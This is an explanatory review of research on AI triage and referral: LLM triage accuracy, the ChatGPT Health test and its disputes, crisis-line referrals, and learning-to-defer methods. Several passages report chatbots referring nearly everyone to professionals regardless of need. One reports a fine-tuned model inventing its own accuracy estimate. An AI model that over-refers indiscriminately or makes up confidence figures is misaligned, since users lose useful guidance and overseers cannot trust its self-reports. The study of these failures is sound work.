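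Administrative faults complicate the comparison further. Most inadequate e-consultations were attempts to arrange appointments or do other paperwork. Many hospital referrals failed because the patient lived outside the hospital's area and the problem was unrelated to what the referring specialist was treating. The reviewers did not apply any administrative test to in-person referrals from primary care. Counting only clinical faults changes the order:

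| Route | Number | Adequate | No clinical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-consultation from primary care | 187 | 77.5% | 96.8% |
| In-person, from primary care | 447 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| In-person, from hospital specialists | 472 | 54.4% | 75.8% |

GPs also chose which patients to refer by e-consultation and which to refer in person. The mix of conditions explains almost none of the gap. If e-consultations had been inadequate as often as in-person referrals for the same conditions, 35.5% would have been inadequate, close to the 36.9% for in-person referrals. But GPs may have used e-consultation for patients whose problem could be put as one clear question, and in-person referral for those whose problem they couldn't make sense of. To separate this selection from any effect of the route, researchers would have to randomly assign the route for patients whom a GP wants to refer, then follow what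 happens to them. Díez and colleagues did not assess the specialists' answers or the patients' outcomes.

### Language models that choose the destination

Several recent studies have asked language models to sort patients by specialty or urgency. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from 2025 the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. Each model chose one of 15 destinations and one of five levels of urgency. The best model matched the doctor's choice of destination for 67.1% of patients. Agreement on urgency was only moderate, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, of at most 0.47. The models tended to over-triage.

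The errors were concentrated in a few destinations. Each destination was given a score that combines detection rate and conversion rate, where 1 is perfect. The model with the best overall match scored 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.85 for paediatrics, but 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the sickest patients, and 0.02 for orthopaedics. A model that can identify eye problems can presumably recognise a broken wrist, so the orthopaedics score probably reflects how this hospital assigns patients. The list of destinations mixed specialties with a fast track for minor cases, so one injury could fit two of them. The prompt did not explain these local rules, and a model can't infer them on its own.

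Labelled examples are one way to teach AI systems to route referrals. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage*, Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues (2026) had five systems sort 3,831 real Portuguese referrals into 16 categories of eye complaint. Average accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.4% after the systems saw 957 referrals that ophthalmologists had sorted. Several systems exceeded 90% on common categories such as diabetic screening, but all did badly on rare ones, including sudden loss of vision, where a mistake could lead to blindness. The researchers left out referrals that did not clearly fit any category, which made the task easier than it would be in a clinic.

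In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) tested 23 newer models on 20 invented referrals and compared their ratings with the consensus of four rheumatologists. The best models matched the consensus on 18 referrals. With a detailed prompt that included the clinic's expectations and examples of each level of urgency, small, cheap models did nearly as well as large ones. Even with that prompt, some models rated cases as less urgent than the rheumatologists did.

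Before they reached a consensus, all four rheumatologists chose the same level of urgency for only half of the cases, and any two of them agreed 68% of the time. These figures don't show that the models did better than the rheumatologists, because the consensus was easier to match than a single colleague's choice. For eight of the 20 cases, it accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and Roberts did not score the individual rheumatologists by the same rule. With only 20 cases, a model that gets 18 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

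The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. Two rheumatologists were within one level of each other 98% of the time, so they mostly disagreed about borderline cases. A model with the same overall agreement could make its errors on clear cases, which would be far more dangerous.

In *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), five models rated the urgency of 100 invented referrals for problems of the eyelid, tear duct and eye socket. Their ratings exactly matched those of two surgeons on 24% to 41% of cases. The paper reports that the models over-triaged 51% to 74% of cases and under-triaged at most 8%, and calls this a cautious tendency. But it also reports that the best model recognised only 76.1% of the urgent referrals. The percentages imply that 71 of the 100 cases were urgent, so that model rated 17 urgent cases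 as non-urgent, an under-triage rate of at least 17%. The two sets of figures can't both be right. The simplest explanation is that the paper swapped over-triage and under-triage, in which case the models' ratings would make patients wait too long.

Older systems have much the same gap between testing and use. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, found ten studies up to February 2024 that compared language-processing software with human triage of outpatient referrals. Seven reported high accuracy. But only two tested the software on new referrals as they arrived, and only one system, in Chile, was in live use. Hospital staff there could choose to use it to correct human sorting errors.

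All these studies score a model by whether it agrees with a clinician, and clinicians can be wrong. Roberts cites a series of rheumatology patients in which the specialist changed the urgency rating of almost half the referrals after seeing the patient, and about one in six truly urgent patients had been given too low a priority. A better test would compare both the model's choice and the clinician's with what the patient turned out to need.

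### A person in distress

Routing is hardest when a delay could be fatal and the person may not want to talk to anyone but the AI. Suppose someone tells a chatbot late at night that they can't see the point of going on. The chatbot could suggest a crisis line, a therapist, a family doctor or a friend.

Crisis lines are open when other people who could take the case are asleep, and their staff know how to ask about suicide. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), Gould, Kalafat and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres. Callers became significantly less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling over the following weeks. Only 380 callers took part in the follow-up, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have felt better anyway, as some would, since people tend to call at their worst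 moment. The evidence that a call helps during the crisis is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents later suicides.

Crisis lines have limited capacity. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The American crisis line, 988, received more than 10 million calls, texts and chats in its first two years, or about 100,000 a week. If a fifth of those ChatGPT users were American and a tenth of them contacted 988, the line would get 24,000 more contacts a week, an increase of nearly a quarter. The US health department reported that the average wait for an answer fell from 2 minutes 39 seconds to 41 seconds in the line's first year, after a large increase in funding. A surge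 of callers who were sad but in no danger could lengthen the wait again.

Unlike a crisis line, a therapist can treat the cause of the distress over months. Someone who already has a therapist should usually tell them about the distress soon, but a new patient may wait weeks for a first appointment. A family doctor may know the person's history and can prescribe medication, check for physical causes and arrange mental health care, but both doctors and therapists are unlikely to answer at midnight.

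Friends are the most plentiful people to refer a case to, and a friend may be able to come over. Friends can also stay in touch for weeks afterwards, whereas a different stranger would answer each call to a crisis line. But a friend can't assess the risk as a trained counsellor can, and may panic, keep a dangerous secret or be part of the problem. A chatbot could leave a teenager worse off by alerting parents who are the source of the distress.

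OpenAI's features have moved towards involving people the user knows. In August 2025, the company described plans to let users message or call a saved contact with one click, with suggested words to start the conversation. The next month it introduced alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. If the system detects signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case before the company contacts the parents. This is a handover that doesn't require the teenager's agreement at the time. The saved-contact design leaves the decision to the user, so it is less likely to reach someone unsafe, but it fails if the user is too ashamed or exhausted to press the button.

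The choice of referral should depend mostly on how much danger the person is in. If someone has a suicide plan and the means to carry it out, the chatbot should immediately direct them to emergency services or a crisis line and ask whether anyone can stay with them in the meantime. If someone is lonely after a break-up and has no thoughts of suicide, talking to a friend that night is a better first step than calling a crisis line, and they should see a doctor if the low mood persists. Many people fall between these two cases and may need a crisis line that night and a doctor the following week. The chatbot can ask whom they trust and help them write the first message, because making contact is hard for someone in distress and a list of phone numbers doesn't make it easier.

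## Tests of AI advice: written cases and audits of conversations

Researchers usually test an AI's referral advice on written cases, called vignettes. Clinicians describe a patient, agree on how soon that patient needs care, and compare the AI's advice with their answer. Because they settle the answer in advance, they can count both missed and needless referrals. They can also change one detail, such as the patient's sex, and see whether the advice changes.

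### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, days after OpenAI launched it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests, for a total of 60 cases.

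The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each case and had it choose one of four levels of urgency, for a total of 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race (white or Black), the patient's sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and whether someone else had commented on how serious the problem was.

Three doctors had independently chosen the right level for each case, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). In half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had one right answer:

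| Right answer | Cases | Responses | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged in 83 of its 128 responses for people who could have stayed at home (65%), mostly by one level, and never sent them to an emergency department.

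Remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" affected the borderline cases, where two levels were acceptable. The advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when a remark was included and 3.3% when it was not. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. The raw odds differ by a factor of about 4.5.

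Some remarks raised false alarm rather than giving false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. A relative who plays down the symptoms can therefore sway the chatbot in borderline cases, but the remarks had no significant effect on the cases with one right answer. Race and sex had no significant effect either, though the study was too small to rule out an effect.

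The researchers also checked when ChatGPT Health showed its banner for the 988 crisis line. It appeared for only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. In one case, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which don't indicate suicide risk.

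### Why more caution would not fix it

ChatGPT Health missed emergencies and also made needless referrals. Either error alone would suggest that its referral threshold was set wrong, but because it made both, lowering the threshold for every case would reduce missed emergencies and increase needless referrals, and raising it would do the opposite.

OpenAI could instead change the thresholds separately, so that ChatGPT Health sent people to an emergency department more readily but to an ordinary appointment less readily. This would work only if the chatbot rated emergencies as more urgent than other cases, because no threshold can separate two patients with the same rating. The chatbot often didn't rate them as more urgent. In 13 of 16 responses, it told a man with a sore throat and a slightly raised temperature to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It gave the same advice in 15 of 16 responses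 to a man whose asthma attack had not eased after four uses of an inhaler.

If OpenAI had changed every "24–48 hours" to "go to the emergency department now", ChatGPT Health would have caught all 33 missed emergencies. But it would also have sent in at least 136 people who did not have emergencies (the 123 for whom 24–48 hours was right and the 13 with sore throats). ChatGPT Health needed better selection accuracy, which requires getting more information or making better use of what it had.

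When the message included test results, over-triage of people who could stay at home fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. One of the emergencies was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up dangerously in the blood. ChatGPT Health told this patient to go to an emergency department in all 16 responses when it had only the symptoms, and in 11 of 16 when it also had blood results. Some of the responses that missed the emergency described normal potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring.

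### Disputes about the test

The 52% comes from four cases of two illnesses, asthma and ketoacidosis, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), ChatGPT Health missed none of 128 emergencies. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT Health can miss an emergency that is still developing, but not what share of all emergencies it misses.

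An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said the tool was meant for ongoing conversations in which users add context. In the test, ChatGPT Health had to choose a level immediately, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

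Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 cases, without the variants, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a version in a patient's own words, and asked for either a letter from A to D or an ordinary written reply, which two of the six models then converted to a letter. The rate of under-triage on the four emergency cases depended heavily on the combination:

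| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Written reply | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 20.8% |
| Patient's own words | Written reply | 50.0% |

The format matters, as OpenAI said, but the models scored worse in a more natural one. Most of the difference seems to come from converting the replies to letters. When the case was in the patient's own words, every written reply that counted as a miss had been scored as "within 24–48 hours", though the replies typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to an emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. No single letter captures that advice, which is reasonable for someone who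 may have a glucose meter at home.

The right answer for the asthma patient is also disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay these cases, but the doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department. Without test results, the newer models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original wording. With results that included a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide, a sign that the patient is not breathing out enough of it, they chose it in all 12, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16. This comparison is the best evidence that ChatGPT Health had a real weakness, because the newer models were given the same text and also had to answer with a letter.

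Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not retest ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that doctors compared replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, with those of older models and of other doctors who had unlimited time. The new model missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than either the older models or the doctors. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself and used different conversations, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT would now handle the asthma case correctly. The original researchers plan to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

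### Chatbots that rank cases well but set thresholds badly

A larger test of psychiatric cases suggests the opposite problem, that chatbots rate cases as too urgent. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, always by one level. In 763 of their 786 errors (97%), they rated the case as too urgent. They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, rating only 19.6% of them correctly.

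Weilnhammer and colleagues then found that misplaced lines between urgency levels explained the chatbots' errors better than poor ranking of the cases did. They worked out a rule for relabelling each chatbot's answers, such as treating some of its "urgent" ratings as "within a week", and applied it to newly worded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved without any loss in the detection of emergencies. The rule might work less well on new cases, but the result suggests that much of this over-triage, unlike ChatGPT Health's errors, can be fixed by moving thresholds.

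The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so their confidence would not have helped anyone decide which answers to check.

Other tests of recent chatbots also found missed cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on respiratory cases and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, three chatbots under-triaged in 10% to 22% of responses, and the best gave a complete crisis response only 40% of the time. Each test used its own cases and definition of the right answer, so comparing these rates with ChatGPT Health's 52% can't show how much models have improved.

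The instructions given to a model can affect the results as much as the cases do. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that GPT-4o mini, a small older model, under-triaged nearly every urgent case. For a sudden, severe headache that worsened with movement, it usually chose self-care. But the prompt told the model to behave as a layperson, so it may have been imitating the choices a layperson would make.

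### Symptom checkers, language models and laypeople

A chatbot that makes many errors could still help if people make more without it. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of how well each group decides whether and where someone should seek care. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual symptom checkers (apps that ask a series of questions), 57.8% to 76.0% for language models, and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. The averages by urgency differ more:

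| Right level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models look best in the middle row because they chose that level of care so often. Self-care is the lowest level, so every error on a self-care case is a needless referral. The models came close to deferring indiscriminately, since they sent 89% of these cases to a professional, compared with 64% for laypeople, and recognised emergencies no better than laypeople did.

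Most of these models were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. The studies also used different cases, and 17 of the 19 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect. The comparison is more useful as a reminder to include laypeople in such tests, because a chatbot that refers too many people might still refer fewer than would have sought care without its advice.

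There is much less evidence from real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four eligible studies of triage tools in use. All four tools used fixed rules or decision trees, and none used a language model. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%.

Much of that range comes from how researchers counted under-triage. A Finnish tool gave 151 of 877 people (17.2%) less urgent advice than a nurse did, but the researchers classed only 21 of those assessments as unsafe and found no harm when they reviewed them. The 2% is from a Canadian study that counted a missed urgent case only if it could have led to harm. The third study to report an under-triage rate, from the Netherlands, recruited 4,456 people but compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126.

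These rates are also shares of all users, whereas the 52% for ChatGPT Health is a share of emergencies. If 5% of a tool's users have an emergency and the tool misses half of those emergencies, its under-triage rate among all users is 2.5%. Its developer could therefore report a lower rate than the review found for any tool except the Canadian one.

### How often chatbots advise seeing a professional

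Another way to test an AI is to count how often it recommends a professional, without setting a right answer for each case. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, did this with 41 models and 19 mental health cases. They wrote each case as if it came from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient, then asked what the model would recommend. Of the 35,055 replies, 85% advised consulting a professional. The rate was 95% when a patient or caregiver asked and 66% when a clinician did.

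An AI judge counted the replies that advised seeing a doctor. In a sample of 200 replies, it found this advice in 85%, while human coders found it in 74%. The coders disagreed with each other on nearly a quarter of the replies, perhaps because it is unclear whether a phrase like "your doctor may suggest" counts as advice to see one.

Referring clinicians less often makes sense, since they are already professionals. But the 95% rate for patients and caregivers suggests that the models hardly distinguished between patients. Two of the 19 cases were controls, one about ordinary grief three weeks after a spouse's death and one about everyday stress. Even if every reply to a patient or caregiver about the other 17 cases recommended a professional, about half of the replies about the two controls must also have done so for the average to reach 95%.

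The models referred patients more often but also gave them less information. Only one drug has US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what to do, the models recommended it in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients. Patients who haven't heard of the drug have a harder time asking about it at the appointment the chatbot recommended.

A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" warns users to be careful with the answer, but it is not a referral because it leaves out whether they need care, how soon, and from whom. Flathers and colleagues found such a disclaimer in 11% of replies. Among replies to patients, it appeared in 31% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1% of those from the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, while advice to consult a professional fell only from 98% to 93%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that advice in every reply to a patient and never added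 the disclaimer. There was no consistent trend across all developers, but these examples show that models can drop the disclaimer and still refer patients to a professional.

### Missing referrals in real conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 consenting people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated roughly one in five of these as high-risk. One of the researchers read the 128 conversations that the judge had flagged in a sample of 400, and found that in 56 of them ChatGPT left out a referral the user needed or played down how serious the problem was.

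The 56 conversations are 44% of those flagged but 14% of the sample. The judge's rating depends partly on whether a reply has adequate safeguards, so a missing referral may be why a conversation was flagged. The result shows that ChatGPT sometimes fails to refer people who need a referral, but not how often.

It is compatible with the 95% for patients and caregivers in the mental health study. The cases in that study described symptoms and asked what to do, which invites advice to see someone. People often ask ChatGPT something narrower, such as what dose of a drug to take, and it may answer without addressing whether they need a doctor. In one of the harmful conversations, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an exposed infant.

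Many of the necessary facts were in earlier conversations. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave the judge a summary of what each user had revealed earlier, it reclassified about a quarter of the apparently safe conversations as high-risk. Exercise advice that is fine for most people can be dangerous for someone who mentioned recent surgery last month. A chatbot that can use this information to personalise a training plan should also use it to decide whether the person needs to see a doctor first.

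The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries. This seems to contradict OpenAI's account of steady improvement, but the conversations end in February 2026, before GPT-5.5 Instant was released. An AI model judged the conversations, and newer versions of ChatGPT may have answered risky questions that older ones refused.

### When everyone gets the same advice

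Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 3% of them need a doctor. It tells 97% of the people who need one to see a doctor, and 95% of those who don't:

| | Need a doctor | Do not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to see a doctor | 291 | 9,215 | 9,506 |
| Not told to | 9 | 485 | 494 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Before asking the chatbot, each person had a 3% chance of needing a doctor. Of the 9,506 people it told to see one, 291 needed to, or 3.06%. The chatbot detects 97% of the people who need a doctor, but being told to see one barely changes a person's chance of needing one. The few who aren't told to see a doctor learn slightly more, because their chance falls to 1.8%.

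A chatbot that told 80% of the people who needed a doctor to see one, and 10% of those who didn't, would miss 51 more people who needed a doctor than the first chatbot. But the people it referred would have a 20% chance of needing a doctor, compared with 0.7% for the rest, so users would have a reason to act differently depending on whether it referred them. Users of the first chatbot may learn to ignore its advice, as doctors learn to ignore irrelevant alerts.

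Advice to seek care can be informative even if everyone gets it, as long as its urgency varies. ChatGPT Health told most people to see someone, but it never sent a patient who could have stayed at home to an emergency department, so its advice to go to one was a strong signal that the patient needed care. Adding a condition also helps. "See a doctor today if the headache came on suddenly" separates users by a fact that they know and the chatbot lacks. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found conditions of this kind in about 60% of the written replies to patients' own words.

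### Questions, behaviour and outcomes

Most written cases give the AI all the facts at once, so they can't show whether it would have asked for them. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would get worse advice than in the test because they leave out symptoms. OpenAI argues that they would get better advice because the chatbot can ask questions. Either could be true, depending on how good the chatbot's questions are and how well people answer them.

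Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every AI can ask questions and get the same facts. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) instead uses a language model to play the patient. The triage AI starts with only the main complaint, asks follow-up questions, then writes advice for the patient and a summary for a clinician. This tests much more of what a referrer does, though a simulated patient may describe chest pain more clearly than a frightened person would.

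Written cases also can't show what people do with the advice. In the studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, 60% of the people whom the Dutch app over-triaged intended to follow its advice. An American COVID-19 tool directed some patients to emergency care, and 53% of them did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. The advice they ignored may have been good in some cases and bad in others. Randomised trials with real users can measure directly how people respond to advice.

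Finally, the patient in a written case never gets better or worse, so more written cases can't show which doctors are right about the man with asthma. Finding out would take records of what happened to real patients with similar symptoms, including those who stayed at home.

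## Experiments in training models when to hand over

Written cases show which referrals a model already makes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran experiments to find out why models make them, then tried to change the models' behaviour. They gave eight language models four kinds of decision for which they had records of what people had done: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

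Each model first made a prediction, then was given that prediction again and chose whether to act on it or refer the decision to a human. Most prompts also included an accuracy figure, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applications from people with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, the researchers could measure how readily a model referred cases at a given accuracy, separately from its estimate of its own accuracy.

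### The thresholds of eight models

All the models referred less often as the stated accuracy rose, but some referred far more often than others. The table gives each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it referred half of its cases. If an AI should refer when its chance of being right is below 1 − h/e, each threshold also implies a value of e/h, which is how many times worse an error is than taking up the human's time.

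| Model | Accuracy at which it refers half of cases | Implied cost of an error relative to a referral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

The two figures above 100% come from extending a straight line through each model's results. They imply that the model would refer more than half its cases even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

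Model size did not predict the referral threshold. The larger Qwen model referred more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini referred much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that switched to a smaller model to save money could therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its staff. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts included no information about how serious an error would be. All eight models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the figures are less useful than the method, which a developer could repeat on any new model.

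DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model referred 40% of cases without the figure, and had also referred 40% when the stated accuracy was 85%, they took 85% as its estimate. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). However, it is inferred from behaviour, and a model might refer less often without the figure simply because nothing in the prompt mentions the chance of error.

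GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 in one toxic-comment condition. Moving its threshold would reduce one of these errors and worsen the other. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but was still among the most cautious models. A developer therefore has to measure a model's confidence and its threshold separately.

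### Stating the costs and training on worked examples

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as a referral, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason for longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and referring:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
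| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because a model can't work out that 75% is the right threshold without being given the costs. But the costs alone hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B, which needed to reason before it could use them. Reasoning without the costs didn't help either, because although its predictions became more accurate, it referred fewer cases, including some it should have referred.

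The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. Each example showed the same steps: read the accuracy from the prompt, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by how many times worse an error is than a referral, and refer if the result is above 1. If the stated accuracy is 80% and an error is four times as bad as a referral, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act.

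After this training, the model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and on how the prompt expressed the costs. It scored 100% on the film task, which the researchers had left out of training, so it had learned a general procedure.

When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually putting it between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it to use an estimate of its own accuracy but not to make one. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache doesn't tell it how likely its answer is to be right, so a chatbot trained this way would rely on an invented number.

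The 84% figure overstates how well the model can tell which cases to refer. The test used six ratios of the cost of an error to the cost of a referral, from 2 to 50. A model that gave itself an 80% chance of being right on every case would act on all of them at ratios of 2 and 4, and refer all of them at 8 and above. It would often make the right choice, because nearly every case has the same answer at the extreme ratios, but it couldn't tell one case from another. At a ratio of 4, where the answer depends on the case, the fine-tuned model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

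Shaikh trains a function to make the missing estimate, the model's chance of success. A developer collects records of the model's past attempts, marks each as a success or a failure, and fits the function to predict success from raw signals, such as how unsure the model was about the next word. Shaikh tried this on a real pair of coding models, in which the smaller one could pass a task to the larger one partway through. At the same cost, this worked better than waiting for a complete answer before deciding whether to hand over. The method is much easier to apply to code, which a developer can test in seconds, than to headaches, where it may take months to find out whether the chatbot was right.

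### Learning to defer

In those experiments, a model had to judge only its own chance of being right. Learning to defer also uses the human's record. Madras and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed a widely used version of it in 2020. Mou and colleagues describe how the method works.

The system has a classifier that predicts a label and a rule that decides whether to use that prediction or ask the human. Training aims to minimise the total of the classifier's errors on the cases the system keeps and the human's errors on the cases it defers. Because the classifier's errors on deferred cases don't count, it can specialise in the rest.

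A computer can't easily minimise a count of errors, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag's solution was to give the classifier one more output. A model that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia" gets a third option, "defer", and the three scores add up to 1. For each training image, the loss is:

**−log(score of the true label) − log(score of "defer")**

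The second term counts only if the human labelled that image correctly. Training therefore always raises the score of the true label, but raises the score of "defer" only on the kinds of image that the human gets right. Because the scores add up to 1, raising one means lowering others.

With enough data, each label's score approaches its probability divided by 1 + m, where m is the human's chance of being right, and the score of "defer" approaches m/(1 + m). The system chooses the option with the highest score, so it defers when the human is more likely to be right than its most probable label. Suppose an X-ray has a 70% chance of being normal. If the radiologist is right about 90% of such images, "normal" scores 0.37 and "defer" scores 0.47, so the system defers. If the radiologist is right about only 60% of them, "normal" scores 0.44 and "defer" scores 0.38, so the system keeps the case.

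This comparison leaves out the human's time. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) includes a penalty for consulting the human in its general formula but, like most of the field, sets it to zero. A system trained that way, with a 90% chance of reading an X-ray correctly, would send it to a radiologist with a 91% chance, however many patients were waiting.

### Experts who differ, tire and change

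The basic method also assumes a single human whose skill never changes. Researchers have since relaxed each of these assumptions, mostly with simulated experts.

Hospitals have many specialists with different strengths. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a way to choose among them. For each case, the system produces a list of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has one label, the system accepts it. If it has two, such as melanoma and a harmless mole, the system picks the expert with the best record of telling those two apart, even if someone else is more accurate overall.

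They tested this on skin images with nine simulated experts, whose accuracy ranged from 14% to 80%, and on everyday photographs labelled by real people. When labels were scarce, the method exceeded the accuracy of learning to defer with only 8.7% as many labels from each expert. But it never checks whether the chosen expert would do better than the model, so it can refer a case that nobody can solve.

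Staff also change, so a system may have to work with experts it hasn't seen before. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained a system to infer an expert's strengths from a few past decisions, as few as 20 per expert in the hardest test. It soon came close to the accuracy of a system that had each expert's full record. But the ten experts were simulated. On the simpler datasets, each was always right about eight of ten kinds of image and always wrong about the other two, which is much easier to learn than a real doctor's pattern of mistakes.

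A limit on workload changes which cases the human should get. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best policy subtracts a fixed amount from each agent's expected accuracy and gives the case to the agent with the highest result. The amount depends on how scarce that agent's time is. When one human works with one AI, the human should get the cases where their expected accuracy exceeds the AI's by the most.

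The cases where a human helps most may not be the hardest ones. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of being right about one case and the human has a 42% chance, while on another case the AI has a 50% chance and the human 70%. The first case is harder, but handing it over raises the chance of a right answer by only 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the second.

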